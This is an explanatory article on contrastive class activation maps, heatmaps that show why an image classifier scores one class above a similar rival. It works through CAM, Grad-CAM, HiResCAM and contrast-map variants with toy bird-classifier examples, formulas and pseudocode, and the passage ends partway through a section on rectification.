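# Contrastive class activation maps: explaining why an image classifier prefers one class over another

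## Background: class scores, heatmaps and contrastive questions

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as spoonbill, flamingo or heron, without giving reasons. A class activation map partly explains the result with a heatmap of the regions that raised the score of a given class. A contrastive class activation map, or contrast map for short, marks the regions that raised the score of one class above the score of another. If a network labels a photograph "spoonbill", an ordinary class map shows what counted towards "spoonbill", and a contrast map shows what counted towards "spoonbill" rather than, for example, "flamingo".

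### From image to probabilities

The classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each slide small filters over the output of the layer below. A filter produces high numbers where a certain pattern occurs and low numbers elsewhere. The result is a grid called a feature map, which shows roughly where the pattern lies. Each filter and its feature map make up one channel. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, while those in late layers tend to respond to larger things such as beaks or wheels. Feature maps also get smaller in later layers. In many networks the last ones measure only 7 by 7, so each of the 49 cells covers a large patch of the photograph.

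In the commonest design, the network then averages each feature map over all its cells (a step called global average pooling), which leaves one number per channel. For each class it takes a weighted sum of these numbers and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the class's logit, its raw score. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, $w^c_k$ for the weight that training has given channel $k$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ for the bias. The logit is then

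$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right).$$

Logits can take any value, positive or negative. A last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the gaps between logits affect the outcome.

For example, suppose a toy network has four cells, which happen to cover a bird's neck, the sky, the bird's body and some water, and three channels, which respond to pink plumage, short necks and water. (Real channels rarely have such clear meanings.) All biases are zero.

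| Channel | Neck cell | Sky cell | Body cell | Water cell | Average | Weight for spoonbill | Weight for flamingo | Weight for heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink plumage | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Short neck | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The spoonbill logit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 6. The same calculation gives 5 for the flamingo and 2 for the heron. The softmax converts the three logits into probabilities of about 72, 27 and 1 per cent.

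### Three class maps

Averaging throws away position: the logit of 6 carries no trace of where in the picture it came from. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, recovered the position by swapping the order of the two sums. Instead of averaging each feature map and then applying the weights, they applied the weights first and left the cells apart:

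$$M^{\text{CAM}}_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

This is the original class activation map, or CAM. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and wrote the pooling step as a sum, so the cells of the map add up exactly to the class score. They enlarged the map to the size of the photograph to display it. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part, although both maps came from the same activations.

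Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to locate objects using a network trained only on labels for whole images. On the ImageNet localization test, their best network had a top-5 error of 37.1 per cent, close to the 34.2 per cent of the fully supervised AlexNet. But the method requires average pooling followed by a single layer of weights. To use it on other networks, they had to replace the final layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

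Grad-CAM removed that requirement. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the classifier's weights with gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit would change if that activation rose slightly, and any differentiable network has one. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all the cells of a feature map, uses the average as the weight of the whole map, and sets negative totals to zero:

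$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^{\text{Grad}}_c(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} \right).$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero; applying it to a map is called rectification. Selvaraju and colleagues justified this step by arguing that negative regions probably belong to other classes in the picture, and they reported that maps without it located objects less well. Rectification is sensible for finding the dog, but it removes the negative evidence that would help explain why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

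Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, objected to the other step, the averaging. Their own map, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at that same cell and only then adds up the channels:

$$M^{\text{HiRes}}_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}.$$

The difference matters whenever the network gives different weights to different positions, as it does if the last feature maps go straight into a fully connected layer without pooling. Suppose a feature map has four cells with activations 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the weights for some class at these cells are 4, 0, 0 and 0. The logit is 8, and HiResCAM attributes all of it to the first cell, giving 8, 0, 0, 0. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives 2, 2, 0, 0, so the second cell gets the same value as the first, although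 its weight is zero and it has no effect on the logit. Averaging can also hide a change of sign. If the second weight were −2, the average would still be positive (0.5), and Grad-CAM would still mark the second cell as evidence for the class, although that cell lowers the logit.

HiResCAM avoids this because of what may be called its sum property. Suppose the last convolutional layer feeds a single linear layer, with or without pooling in between. Then the logit is a sum of products of weights and activations, plus the bias, and the gradient with respect to each activation is simply the weight that multiplies it. The products in the HiResCAM formula are therefore the very terms that the network adds up to get the logit, sorted by cell:

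$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j} M^{\text{HiRes}}_c(i,j).$$

So each cell's value is the amount that cell contributes to the logit. This argument fails when several layers of weights follow the last convolution, because the gradient then describes only how the logit responds to small changes around the current activations. Draelos and Carin do not claim a guarantee for such networks.

Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling and measured the distance between each map and the locations that had contributed to the score, using photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both with the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class by definition, because the sum property makes it identical to the standard of comparison. Grad-CAM's error is therefore not confined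 to contrived cases. Draelos and Carin also show chest scans in which Grad-CAM badly misplaced the evidence for two lung abnormalities, putting it in the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM put it in the lungs.

People may well prefer the less accurate map. In the same paper, crowd workers compared the two kinds of map for 250 image-class pairs, and for most classes they judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger and more focused on the named object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. But a network may rely on the tracks to recognize a train, and an accurate map would then have to highlight the tracks.

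The dispute largely disappears with average pooling, because every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient, $w^c_k / Z$. Averaging the gradients changes nothing, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same picture, apart from a constant factor and the rectification. This applies to ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets in their usual form. Setpal and Liu (2026) build their contrast map from HiResCAMs in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. They restate the sum property for networks such as ResNet-50 with a linear layer that has no bias, and remark that Grad-CAM lacks the property. The remark is right for networks in general, but in a ResNet-50 with average pooling, only the rectification breaks the sum.

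The toy network uses average pooling too. Its class maps, computed with the HiResCAM formula, are these:

| Cell | Spoonbill map | Flamingo map | Heron map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Water | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum (the logit) | 6 | 5 | 2 |

In the spoonbill heatmap, for instance, the neck cell gets (2 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 2 from the plumage and neck channels. In the flamingo heatmap, the same cell gets (2 × 2 − 1 × 4) / 4 = 0, because the −4 from the short neck cancels the +4 from its pink feathers.

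The tools come from these three methods, but newer ones have since been developed. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers that propose or analyse maps of this kind. Some newer methods don't use gradients. Score-CAM, for example, masks the photograph with each feature map in turn and uses the network's resulting score as that map's weight. LayerCAM keeps the positive gradients cell by cell, which lets it draw finer detail from earlier layers. Other methods work on vision transformers, networks that cut the image into patches and relate them to each other through attention, so patches take the place of cells. Eshghi and colleagues see a general shift away from explaining one class score in one coarse layer, and they name comparison between classes as one of the directions. Grad-CAM is now used mainly for comparison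 with newer methods. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, still call it a standard baseline, but criticise its coarse maps for missing small or faint features.

### "Why P rather than Q?"

All three maps show where the score for a single class came from. Philosophers of science have long suspected that people who ask "why?" usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. But an event has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person asking. In the later *Making a Difference*, he discusses a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to build up food reserves. Both causes are real, but the drought explains why there was a famine this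 year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves may explain why there was one in India rather than in some other country. The peasant and the official have different comparisons in mind, and the comparison determines which cause explains the famine.

In the question "why P rather than Q?", philosophers call P, which happened, the fact, and Q, which did not, the foil. In a classifier, these are the target class and the rival class. Lipton argues that a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. For example, Johnson's steroids explain his beating Christie in a race only if Christie took no steroids. Lipton rejects the view that it is enough to explain P in full and then point out that P ruled out Q. If that were enough, whatever explained why Johnson rather than Christie won would also explain why Johnson rather than Williams won, which need not be true.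 He admits that his account is unfinished, and one of the gaps he lists is what to do when there are several differences and some of them work against the others.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this literature to computer science. His example is an imaginary program that sorts arthropods by their features. To explain why it labelled an image "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs and not eight, without mentioning eyes or wings. If the foil is "fly", the legs no longer help, since flies also have six. In Miller's table of features, only the number of eyes separates beetles from flies. Miller also complains that existing systems mostly answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations, one for each outcome, and leave the person to find the difference. Showing two class maps side by side would have the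 same problem.

Contrast maps need only assume that people often ask contrastive questions, and that a full account of P alone may fail to answer them. Miller makes the stronger claim that people ask only for contrastive explanations. But he also reports that two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, think some why-questions have no hidden foil and come from plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. Philosophers also disagree about whether scientific explanation is contrastive. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes some who hold that all of it is, some who hold that none of it is, and some who think the dispute is merely about words.

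*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome, while a contrastive explanation compares two outcomes for the same input.

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates contrastive questions with a photograph of a spoonbill, which is a pink wading bird like the flamingo and easy to confuse with it. For the question "why spoonbill?", Grad-CAM highlighted the regions that show the shape and colour of the body. For "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the paper's contrastive method highlighted the neck, which in a flamingo is longer and bends in an S. One illustrative photograph can't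 show that such maps are reliable, but it does show that the two questions can have different answers for the same network and image.

The toy network behaves the same way, and we can check why. The body is the brightest cell in the spoonbill map, with 3 of the 6 points, so it is the natural answer to "why spoonbill?" But it also adds 3 points to the flamingo score, so it doesn't help put the spoonbill ahead. The neck favors the spoonbill by 2 points to 0, while the water favors the flamingo by 2 to 1. Lipton's problem of differences that favor opposite sides arises here too, but the contributions are in the same units, so we can add them to get the spoonbill's lead, 2 − 1 = 1 point. If the question is instead why the network chose the spoonbill rather than the heron, the body becomes the largest part of the answer, because it adds nothing to the heron score.

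## Why explain a difference instead of a single score

The toy network is a single made-up case, but two general arguments also support mapping the difference between two logits instead of one logit. The first is that the softmax discards whatever all the logits have in common. The second is that similar classes share features. The second argument is stronger, even though the first is supported by theorems.

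### The softmax depends only on differences

Suppose someone adds the same number $a$ to every logit. The new probability of class $c$ is

$$\frac{e^{s_c+a}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}+a}} = \frac{e^a\, e^{s_c}}{e^a \sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}} = p_c,$$

so nothing changes. Logits of 106, 105 and 102 give the spoonbill the same 72 per cent as logits of 6, 5 and 2. This property is called shift invariance.

With only two classes, a target $t$ and a rival $r$, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_t}$ gives

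$$p_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t}+e^{s_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_t-s_r)}} = \sigma(s_t - s_r).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) prove this identity in *DiffGradCAM* and use it to motivate their contrast map. They argue that because the probability depends on $s_t - s_r$, a heatmap of $s_t$ alone covers only part of the decision. With more than two classes, the ratio of any two probabilities still depends only on the difference between their logits: $p_t/p_r = e^{s_t-s_r}$. The spoonbill is therefore $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the flamingo, whatever the heron's logit is.

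### One prediction, many class maps

A change in the network that shifts the logits can also change the heatmap. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) gives an example in which the weight of a single channel increases by $\delta$ for every class. Every logit then rises by the same amount, $\delta$ times the channel's average activation, so the probabilities don't change. But every class map gains $\delta$ times the channel's feature map, so it becomes brighter wherever the channel is active.

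In the toy network, adding 4 to each of the three water weights raises the logits from 6, 5 and 2 to 10, 9 and 6. The probabilities don't change, but the water cell of the spoonbill map rises from 1 to 5, which makes the water look like the main evidence for the spoonbill.

Oh and Noh describe a related effect that they call sign collapse. Subtracting a large enough number from the weights turns positive contributions negative, again without changing the probabilities. If we subtract 3 from the toy network's plumage weights, the body cell of the spoonbill map falls from 3 to −1.5, and the body disappears from the heatmap after rectification.

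The same trick works on simpler models and other kinds of heatmap. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use it on linear classifiers, where each input feature has one coefficient per class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use it on heatmaps made from the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels. They add an arbitrary function $g(x)$ of the image $x$ to all the logits. This adds the gradient of $g$, which can have any pattern, to every logit gradient, but doesn't change the probabilities or the training loss for any image. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

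Setpal and Liu state the problem for HiResCAM in their Theorem 3.2. Let $M_c$ be the HiResCAM of class $c$, and let $D$ be any grid of numbers of the same size. Replacing every $M_c$ with $M_c + D$ leaves the prediction unchanged, because the sum property turns the cells of each map into a logit, so every logit rises by the same amount, the sum of the cells of $D$. The softmax ignores this shared shift, which is one degree of freedom in the logits but 49 in maps of 7 by 7 cells, since each cell of $D$ can be chosen freely.

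Subtraction removes this freedom. Setpal and Liu define the ContrastiveCAM of a target $t$ against a rival $r$ as

$$C_{t,r}(i,j) = M_t(i,j) - M_r(i,j).$$

If both maps gain $D$, then $(M_t + D) - (M_r + D) = M_t - M_r$, and the contrast map stays the same. This is their Proposition 3.6. The toy network with the raised water weights shows both effects:

| Cell | Spoonbill | Flamingo | Contrast | Spoonbill, water weights +4 | Flamingo, water weights +4 | Contrast, water weights +4 |
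|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Water | 1 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Proposition 3.7 connects the contrast maps to the probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_t}$, as before, but now with any number of classes, gives

$$p_t = \frac{1}{\sum_c e^{-(s_t-s_c)}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c \exp\left(-\sum_{i,j} C_{t,c}(i,j)\right)}.$$

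The outer sum runs over all the classes, including the target. The target's contrast map against itself is zero everywhere, so it contributes $e^0 = 1$. For the spoonbill, the contrast map sums to 1 against the flamingo and to 4 against the heron, and $1/(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-4})$ is about 0.72, as it should be. The formula needs a contrast map for every rival, because a single map determines only the ratio between two probabilities.

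If the classifier has biases, the difference $b_t - b_c$ has to be added to each inner sum, and no cell of the map accounts for it.

The second part of the proposition is that a cell that is zero in all the target's contrast maps has no influence on the prediction. Such a cell may still raise the logits, as long as it raises them all equally. A cell that is zero in a single class map can still influence the prediction. The neck cell is zero in the flamingo map, but it adds 2 points to the spoonbill's score, and without them the flamingo would win with about 71 per cent. "Influence" here means only what the cell adds to the scores for this photograph. The sky cell is zero in every map, but pasting a second bird into the sky could easily change the prediction.

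### How much the shift argument proves

The objections in the next few paragraphs are reasoning from the algebra above, not published results.

A trained network has one set of weights and, for a given photograph, one set of activations, so it has only one HiResCAM for "spoonbill". Adding $D$ to that map gives the HiResCAM of a different network that outputs the same probabilities.

Such networks exist. Adding the same amount to a channel's weight for every class adds a multiple of that channel's feature map to every class's map. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels for only 49 cells, which is usually enough to build any $D$ for one photograph. To get a chosen $D$ for every photograph, one could add a channel that produces the desired pattern and give it the same weight for all classes. The original map is still a correct record of how the original network computed its logit.

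The theorem shows that a class map can contain a component with no bearing on the decision, and that you can't tell from one class map how large this component is. It may be small in ordinary networks, but someone can make it large by training a network to mislead. It can also grow unintentionally when training rewards the network for a good-looking heatmap. Setpal and Liu trained a ResNet-50 with GALS, a method that pushes the Grad-CAM heatmap towards a desired region. They show photographs in which the trained network's HiResCAM highlights the object, while the contrast map highlights the background and the network predicts the class that usually goes with that background. These are selected examples, so they show that the two maps can differ in this way, but not how often they do.

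The uniqueness in Proposition 3.6 also holds only against shifts common to all classes. Adding a grid $E$ whose cells sum to zero only to the spoonbill map leaves the spoonbill logit at 6 and the other logits and the prediction unchanged, but it changes the contrast map by $E$. If $E$ is −2 in the neck cell and +2 in the sky cell, the contrast map against the flamingo goes from 2, 0, 0, −1 to 0, 2, 0, −1, so the sky now appears to be the reason for choosing the spoonbill.

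Two networks can make identical predictions and still have different contrast maps, because average pooling ignores the order of the cells. Suppose we take a trained network with average pooling and shift each of its last feature maps one cell to the right, wrapping the last column round to the front. The averages stay the same, so the logits and probabilities also stay the same for every possible image. But every class map and contrast map moves by one cell. We can't tell from the predictions alone which of the two contrast maps is correct, and the same is true of the class maps.

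Apart from biases, the cells of a contrast map must sum to $\ln(p_t/p_r)$, which anyone can calculate from the network's predictions, whereas the predictions don't determine the total of a class map. For both kinds of map, how the total is divided among the cells depends on the network's internals, and a contrast map's division is only as trustworthy as those of the class maps it comes from.

Another weakness of pixel gradients is that they can differ greatly between two networks that nearly agree. Srinivas and Fleuret demonstrate this for the loss by adding a ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, with a very small height $\epsilon$ and a very high frequency $m$. The loss changes by at most $\epsilon$, but its gradient can change by any amount, because the ripple's slope grows with $m$. Adding the ripple to one logit would have the same effect on the gradient of a logit difference, since subtraction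 cancels only a shift that is exactly the same for all classes.

### Features that similar classes share

The other argument, which doesn't need a hypothetical second network, is that a feature can raise the logits of the target and a similar class by the same amount. A map of the target's logit will correctly highlight that feature, but the feature doesn't help explain why the target scored higher than the similar class.

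Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, trace the overlap to the weights. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the difference between two class maps is

$$M_t(i,j) - M_r(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k (w^t_k - w^r_k) A^k_{ij}.$$

If two classes have similar weights after training, the right-hand side is small in every cell and the two heatmaps look alike for any photograph. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between the weights of different classes and found it was low for most pairs but high for some. Their example is the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, two birds with blue bodies that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. For a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, the class maps for the two species were nearly identical, and both concentrated on the body. When they subtracted one logit from the other, the resulting map highlighted the wings.

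Zhang and colleagues attribute such coarse heatmaps to what the map explains, which is a single class's logit. Even a more refined explanation of the Blue Grosbeak's logit would have to include the blue body, because the body raises that logit. Others had blamed the way a CAM is computed, in a single pass through the network, and had proposed slower methods that perturb the image many times.

Wang and Wang also tested Grad-CAM on a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The network gave the northern fulmar, a similar seabird, a probability of 0.731 and the albatross only 0.221. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. When Wang and Wang blurred the pixels that the albatross map marked as negative, the albatross's probability fell below 0.05. It should have risen, or at least not fallen much, if the map had separated the evidence for the albatross from the evidence against it. When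 they instead blurred the negative pixels of a contrastive version of Grad-CAM, which subtracts a weighted mix of the other classes, the albatross's probability rose to 0.835.

Wang and Wang got the same result when they repeated the exercise on images of 200 bird species. They used a network called VGG-16 and included only images where the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They counted only the two most probable classes, so the two shares added up to 1. The runner-up's average share was 0.29 at first. It rose to 0.41 when they kept the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as positive for the runner-up and blurred the rest, and to 0.78 when they used the contrastive map instead. Many of the pixels that Grad-CAM marked for the runner-up mattered just as much to the leading class.

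Wang and Wang also tested whether raising a class's logit is a good way to raise its probability. Using nine networks and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they changed the pixels very slightly in the direction given by each explanation. Following the gradient of the target's logit raised the logit, but the changes in the logit didn't match the changes in probability or accuracy. Their weighted contrast did best on both probability and accuracy. This was expected, because they prove that the weighted contrast is equivalent to the gradient of the probability itself. The mismatch between logit and probability is more informative. It can arise when a change to the image raises a rival's score as much as the target's.

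This argument depends on how similar the classes are, and Zhang and colleagues found that most pairs of classes have quite different weights. The toy network's spoonbill and heron maps overlap only in the water, so subtracting the heron map changes little outside the water. A contrast map helps most with similar classes, such as bird species or car models, which the network has the most difficulty telling apart.

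### When a single-class map is the better choice

Sometimes a person only wants to locate the spoonbill, or to check that the network has noticed it at all. The heatmap then needs to include the pink body, which a contrast with the flamingo would remove. Wang and Wang argue for contrast, but they report that maps of the logit locate objects better, while maps of the probability are better at separating classes. They let the choice depend on the purpose.

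Srinivas and Fleuret give even a single logit a meaning of its own by reading $e^{s_c}$ as proportional to a probability density, or how common an image like this one is among the images of class $c$. On this reading, the spoonbill logit measures how much the photograph looks like a spoonbill, and the part that all the logits share measures how much it looks like a natural photograph of anything. The softmax cancels the shared part, which doesn't help to choose between classes.

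However, ordinary training does not directly train the network to get these densities right. Srinivas and Fleuret tested an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that it assigned higher densities to images with added noise than to the real ones. An extra training term that improved the densities also made the pixel gradients better at identifying unimportant pixels, but accuracy fell from 78 to 72 per cent. The improved network's gradients even identified the original network's unimportant pixels better than the original's own gradients did. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logit gradients describe the implicit density rather than the decision, and they advise against using them to explain a classifier. The density roughly answers the question of what looks like a spoonbill, but only if the network has learned it well.

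Single-class maps are easier to justify when the network has no softmax. Many classifiers recognize several things in one image, such as two different abnormalities in a chest scan, and give each class its own sigmoid, $p_c = \sigma(s_c)$. The probabilities needn't add up to one. Adding the same number to every logit changes every probability, so the shift argument doesn't apply. Each output is the probability that a class is present, and its class map already shows the evidence for presence over absence. The same is true of a two-class network with a single logit and a sigmoid. Setpal and Liu note that HiResCAM is already contrastive for such a network, and Wang and Wang prove that under gradient descent the network's weights correspond to the difference between the two sets of weights in the softmax version.

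Oh and Noh build their remedy on this. They freeze a trained softmax network and add a copy of its final layers, with fresh weights and a separate sigmoid for each class. They train only the copy, treating each class as its own yes-or-no problem. The softmax still chooses the class, and the heatmap comes from the sigmoid copy, without any subtraction. To test the heatmaps, they measured how much the network's confidence falls when each pixel is dimmed according to the heatmap. For CAM on a ResNet-50 and the 200 bird species, the average drop improved from 44 to 14 per cent. Results elsewhere were mixed. For CAM on a VGG-16 and a collection of car models, the drop worsened from 31 to 44 per cent.

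The sigmoid copy has its own weights and takes no part in choosing the class, so its heatmap explains what the copy has learned about spoonbills from the shared feature maps, not why the softmax scored the spoonbill above the flamingo. Features common to both birds also remain a problem, since a pink body can raise the sigmoid output for either class.

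## Building a map for one pair of classes

To make a contrast map you need a trained network, a photograph, a target class $t$ and a rival class $r$. You don't need a photograph of the rival, as Zhang and colleagues stress about their contrast map, Finer-CAM. It highlighted the distinctive wings of the Blue Grosbeak using the classifier's weights for the Grandala instead of a picture of one.

### The procedure

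To build the map, we run the photograph through the network and store the logits and the feature maps of one layer. The network should be in evaluation mode, which turns off random steps used only in training, such as dropout.

The map is usually computed at the last convolutional layer. pytorch-grad-cam's *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the guide to an open-source library of heatmap methods, recommends the last block of the fourth stage for a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, and the end of the convolutional part for a VGG. The library can also average the maps from several layers, which may help a user who doesn't know which layer will work best. However, HiResCAM's sum property is guaranteed only at the last convolutional layer, so the averaged map generally lacks it.

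The last layer gives a coarse map. In some experiments, Setpal and Liu increased the resolution from 7 by 7 cells to 14 by 14 by changing the final downsampling step of a ResNet-50 so that it no longer halved the grid. But they also fine-tuned the altered network, so the finer maps explain a different classifier from the original.

Next, compute the HiResCAM of each class from the same feature maps, keep the negative values, and subtract one map from the other. In pseudocode, with `b` for the biases:

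```
A, s  = run(network, image)              # feature maps and logits
M_t   = sum over k of grad(s[t], A)[k] * A[k]
M_r   = sum over k of grad(s[r], A)[k] * A[k]
C     = M_t - M_r                        # signed, one value per cell

gap   = (s[t] - s[r]) - (b[t] - b[r])
check that sum(C) equals gap, up to rounding

limit = largest absolute value in C
show enlarge(C) over image, colours from -limit to +limit
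```

The check follows from the sum property. The cells of $M_t$ add up to $s_t - b_t$ and those of $M_r$ to $s_r - b_r$, so

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{t,r}(i,j) = (s_t - s_r) - (b_t - b_r).$$

If the two sides differ by the same amount for every photograph, that suggests the code has mishandled the biases. A difference that varies between photographs suggests that some step has rectified the class maps, or that the network does something nonlinear between the chosen layer and the logits. Passing the check doesn't prove that the map is right, since a map accidentally flipped left to right has the same sum.

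The check has to come before the map is enlarged, because enlarging a 7 by 7 grid to fit a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels turns 49 numbers into about 50,000, which no longer add up to the difference between the logits. The smooth transitions in the enlarged map come from interpolation and contain no detail finer than a cell of the original grid.

The colours should show the sign. A common choice is red above zero, blue below zero and white at zero, with limits equally far from zero. If the cells range from −1 to 2, the limits should be −2 and 2. A scale from −1 to 2 would put white at 0.5, and a cell at zero would look pale blue, as if it slightly favoured the rival. Maps of the same photograph against different rivals need the same limits, or a difference of 2 in one map will look as strong as a difference of 5 in another.

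### A worked example

The spoonbill network can't illustrate every step, because none of its class maps has a negative cell. Here is another toy network, with four cells, three channels, no biases and average pooling. Its classes are three kinds of bird, P, Q and R.

| Channel | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average | Weight for P | Weight for Q | Weight for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
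| Body | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wing | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The logits are 7 for P, 6 for Q and 0 for R, so the network gives P a probability of about 73 per cent and Q about 27 per cent. The class maps and the two contrast maps for P are these:

| Cell | P map | Q map | R map | P minus Q | P minus R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
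| Top left (body) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top right (body) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left (body and wing) | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Both contrast maps pass the check, with sums of 1 and 7. In the map against Q, the two cells that contain only the body are zero because the body counts equally for P and Q. The wing cell favors P by 2 points, and the background favors Q by 1. In the map against R, the body cells are positive because the body counts more for P than for R.

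### One gradient instead of two maps

The pseudocode computes two gradients, but one is enough. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and HiResCAM multiplies both gradients by the same activations, so

$$M_t(i,j) - M_r(i,j) = \sum_k \left( \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial s_r}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right) A^k_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial (s_t - s_r)}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}.$$

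You can therefore subtract the logits first and compute a single HiResCAM of their difference. This works at any layer of any differentiable network, even when the cells don't add up to the logits.

Zhang and colleagues build Finer-CAM in this way, but they start from Grad-CAM. They average the gradient of the difference over all the cells to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^{t,r}_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial (s_t - \gamma s_r)}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \alpha^t_k - \gamma\, \alpha^r_k.$$

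The comparison strength $\gamma$ sets how much of the rival's logit to subtract, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain difference. Finer-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the channels, averages over the rivals if there are several, and rectifies the result. It differs from ordinary Grad-CAM only in the quantity whose gradient it computes, so an existing Grad-CAM implementation needs very little new code.

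A network with average pooling and one linear layer needs no gradient calculation, because the formula given earlier for the difference between two class maps uses only the weights and activations. For each cell, the formula multiplies each channel's activation by the target's weight minus the rival's, adds up the products and divides by $Z$. Setpal and Liu use this closed form during training, when they need contrast maps against all the other classes for every image and computing a separate gradient for each map would be slow.

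In the example, the weights for P minus those for Q are 0 for the body, 2 for the wing and −1 for the background. The activations in the bottom left cell are 4, 4 and 0, so its value is (0 × 4 + 2 × 4 − 1 × 0) / 4 = 2, as in the table. The closed form also shows how much each channel adds. Against R, the weight differences are 1, 4 and 0, so the body adds 1 point to the bottom left cell and the wing adds 4, for a total of 5. Of the wing's 4 points, 1 comes from P's weight for the wing and 3 come from R's weight of −3, so most of the wing's contribution comes from counting against R.

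Finer-CAM also works with text in place of fixed classes. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, scores an image against a text by the similarity between their vectors. The text vectors replace the classifier's weights, and the rest of the method stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues asked for "red epaulets", the red shoulder patches of a bird, Grad-CAM's map showed only a weak response. Subtracting the score for "bird" produced a map that located the patches.

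### Why rectification comes last

Subtracting two rectified heatmaps loses evidence, as the comparison of P with R shows:

| Cell | P map | R map | P minus R | R map, rectified | P minus R, rectified first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

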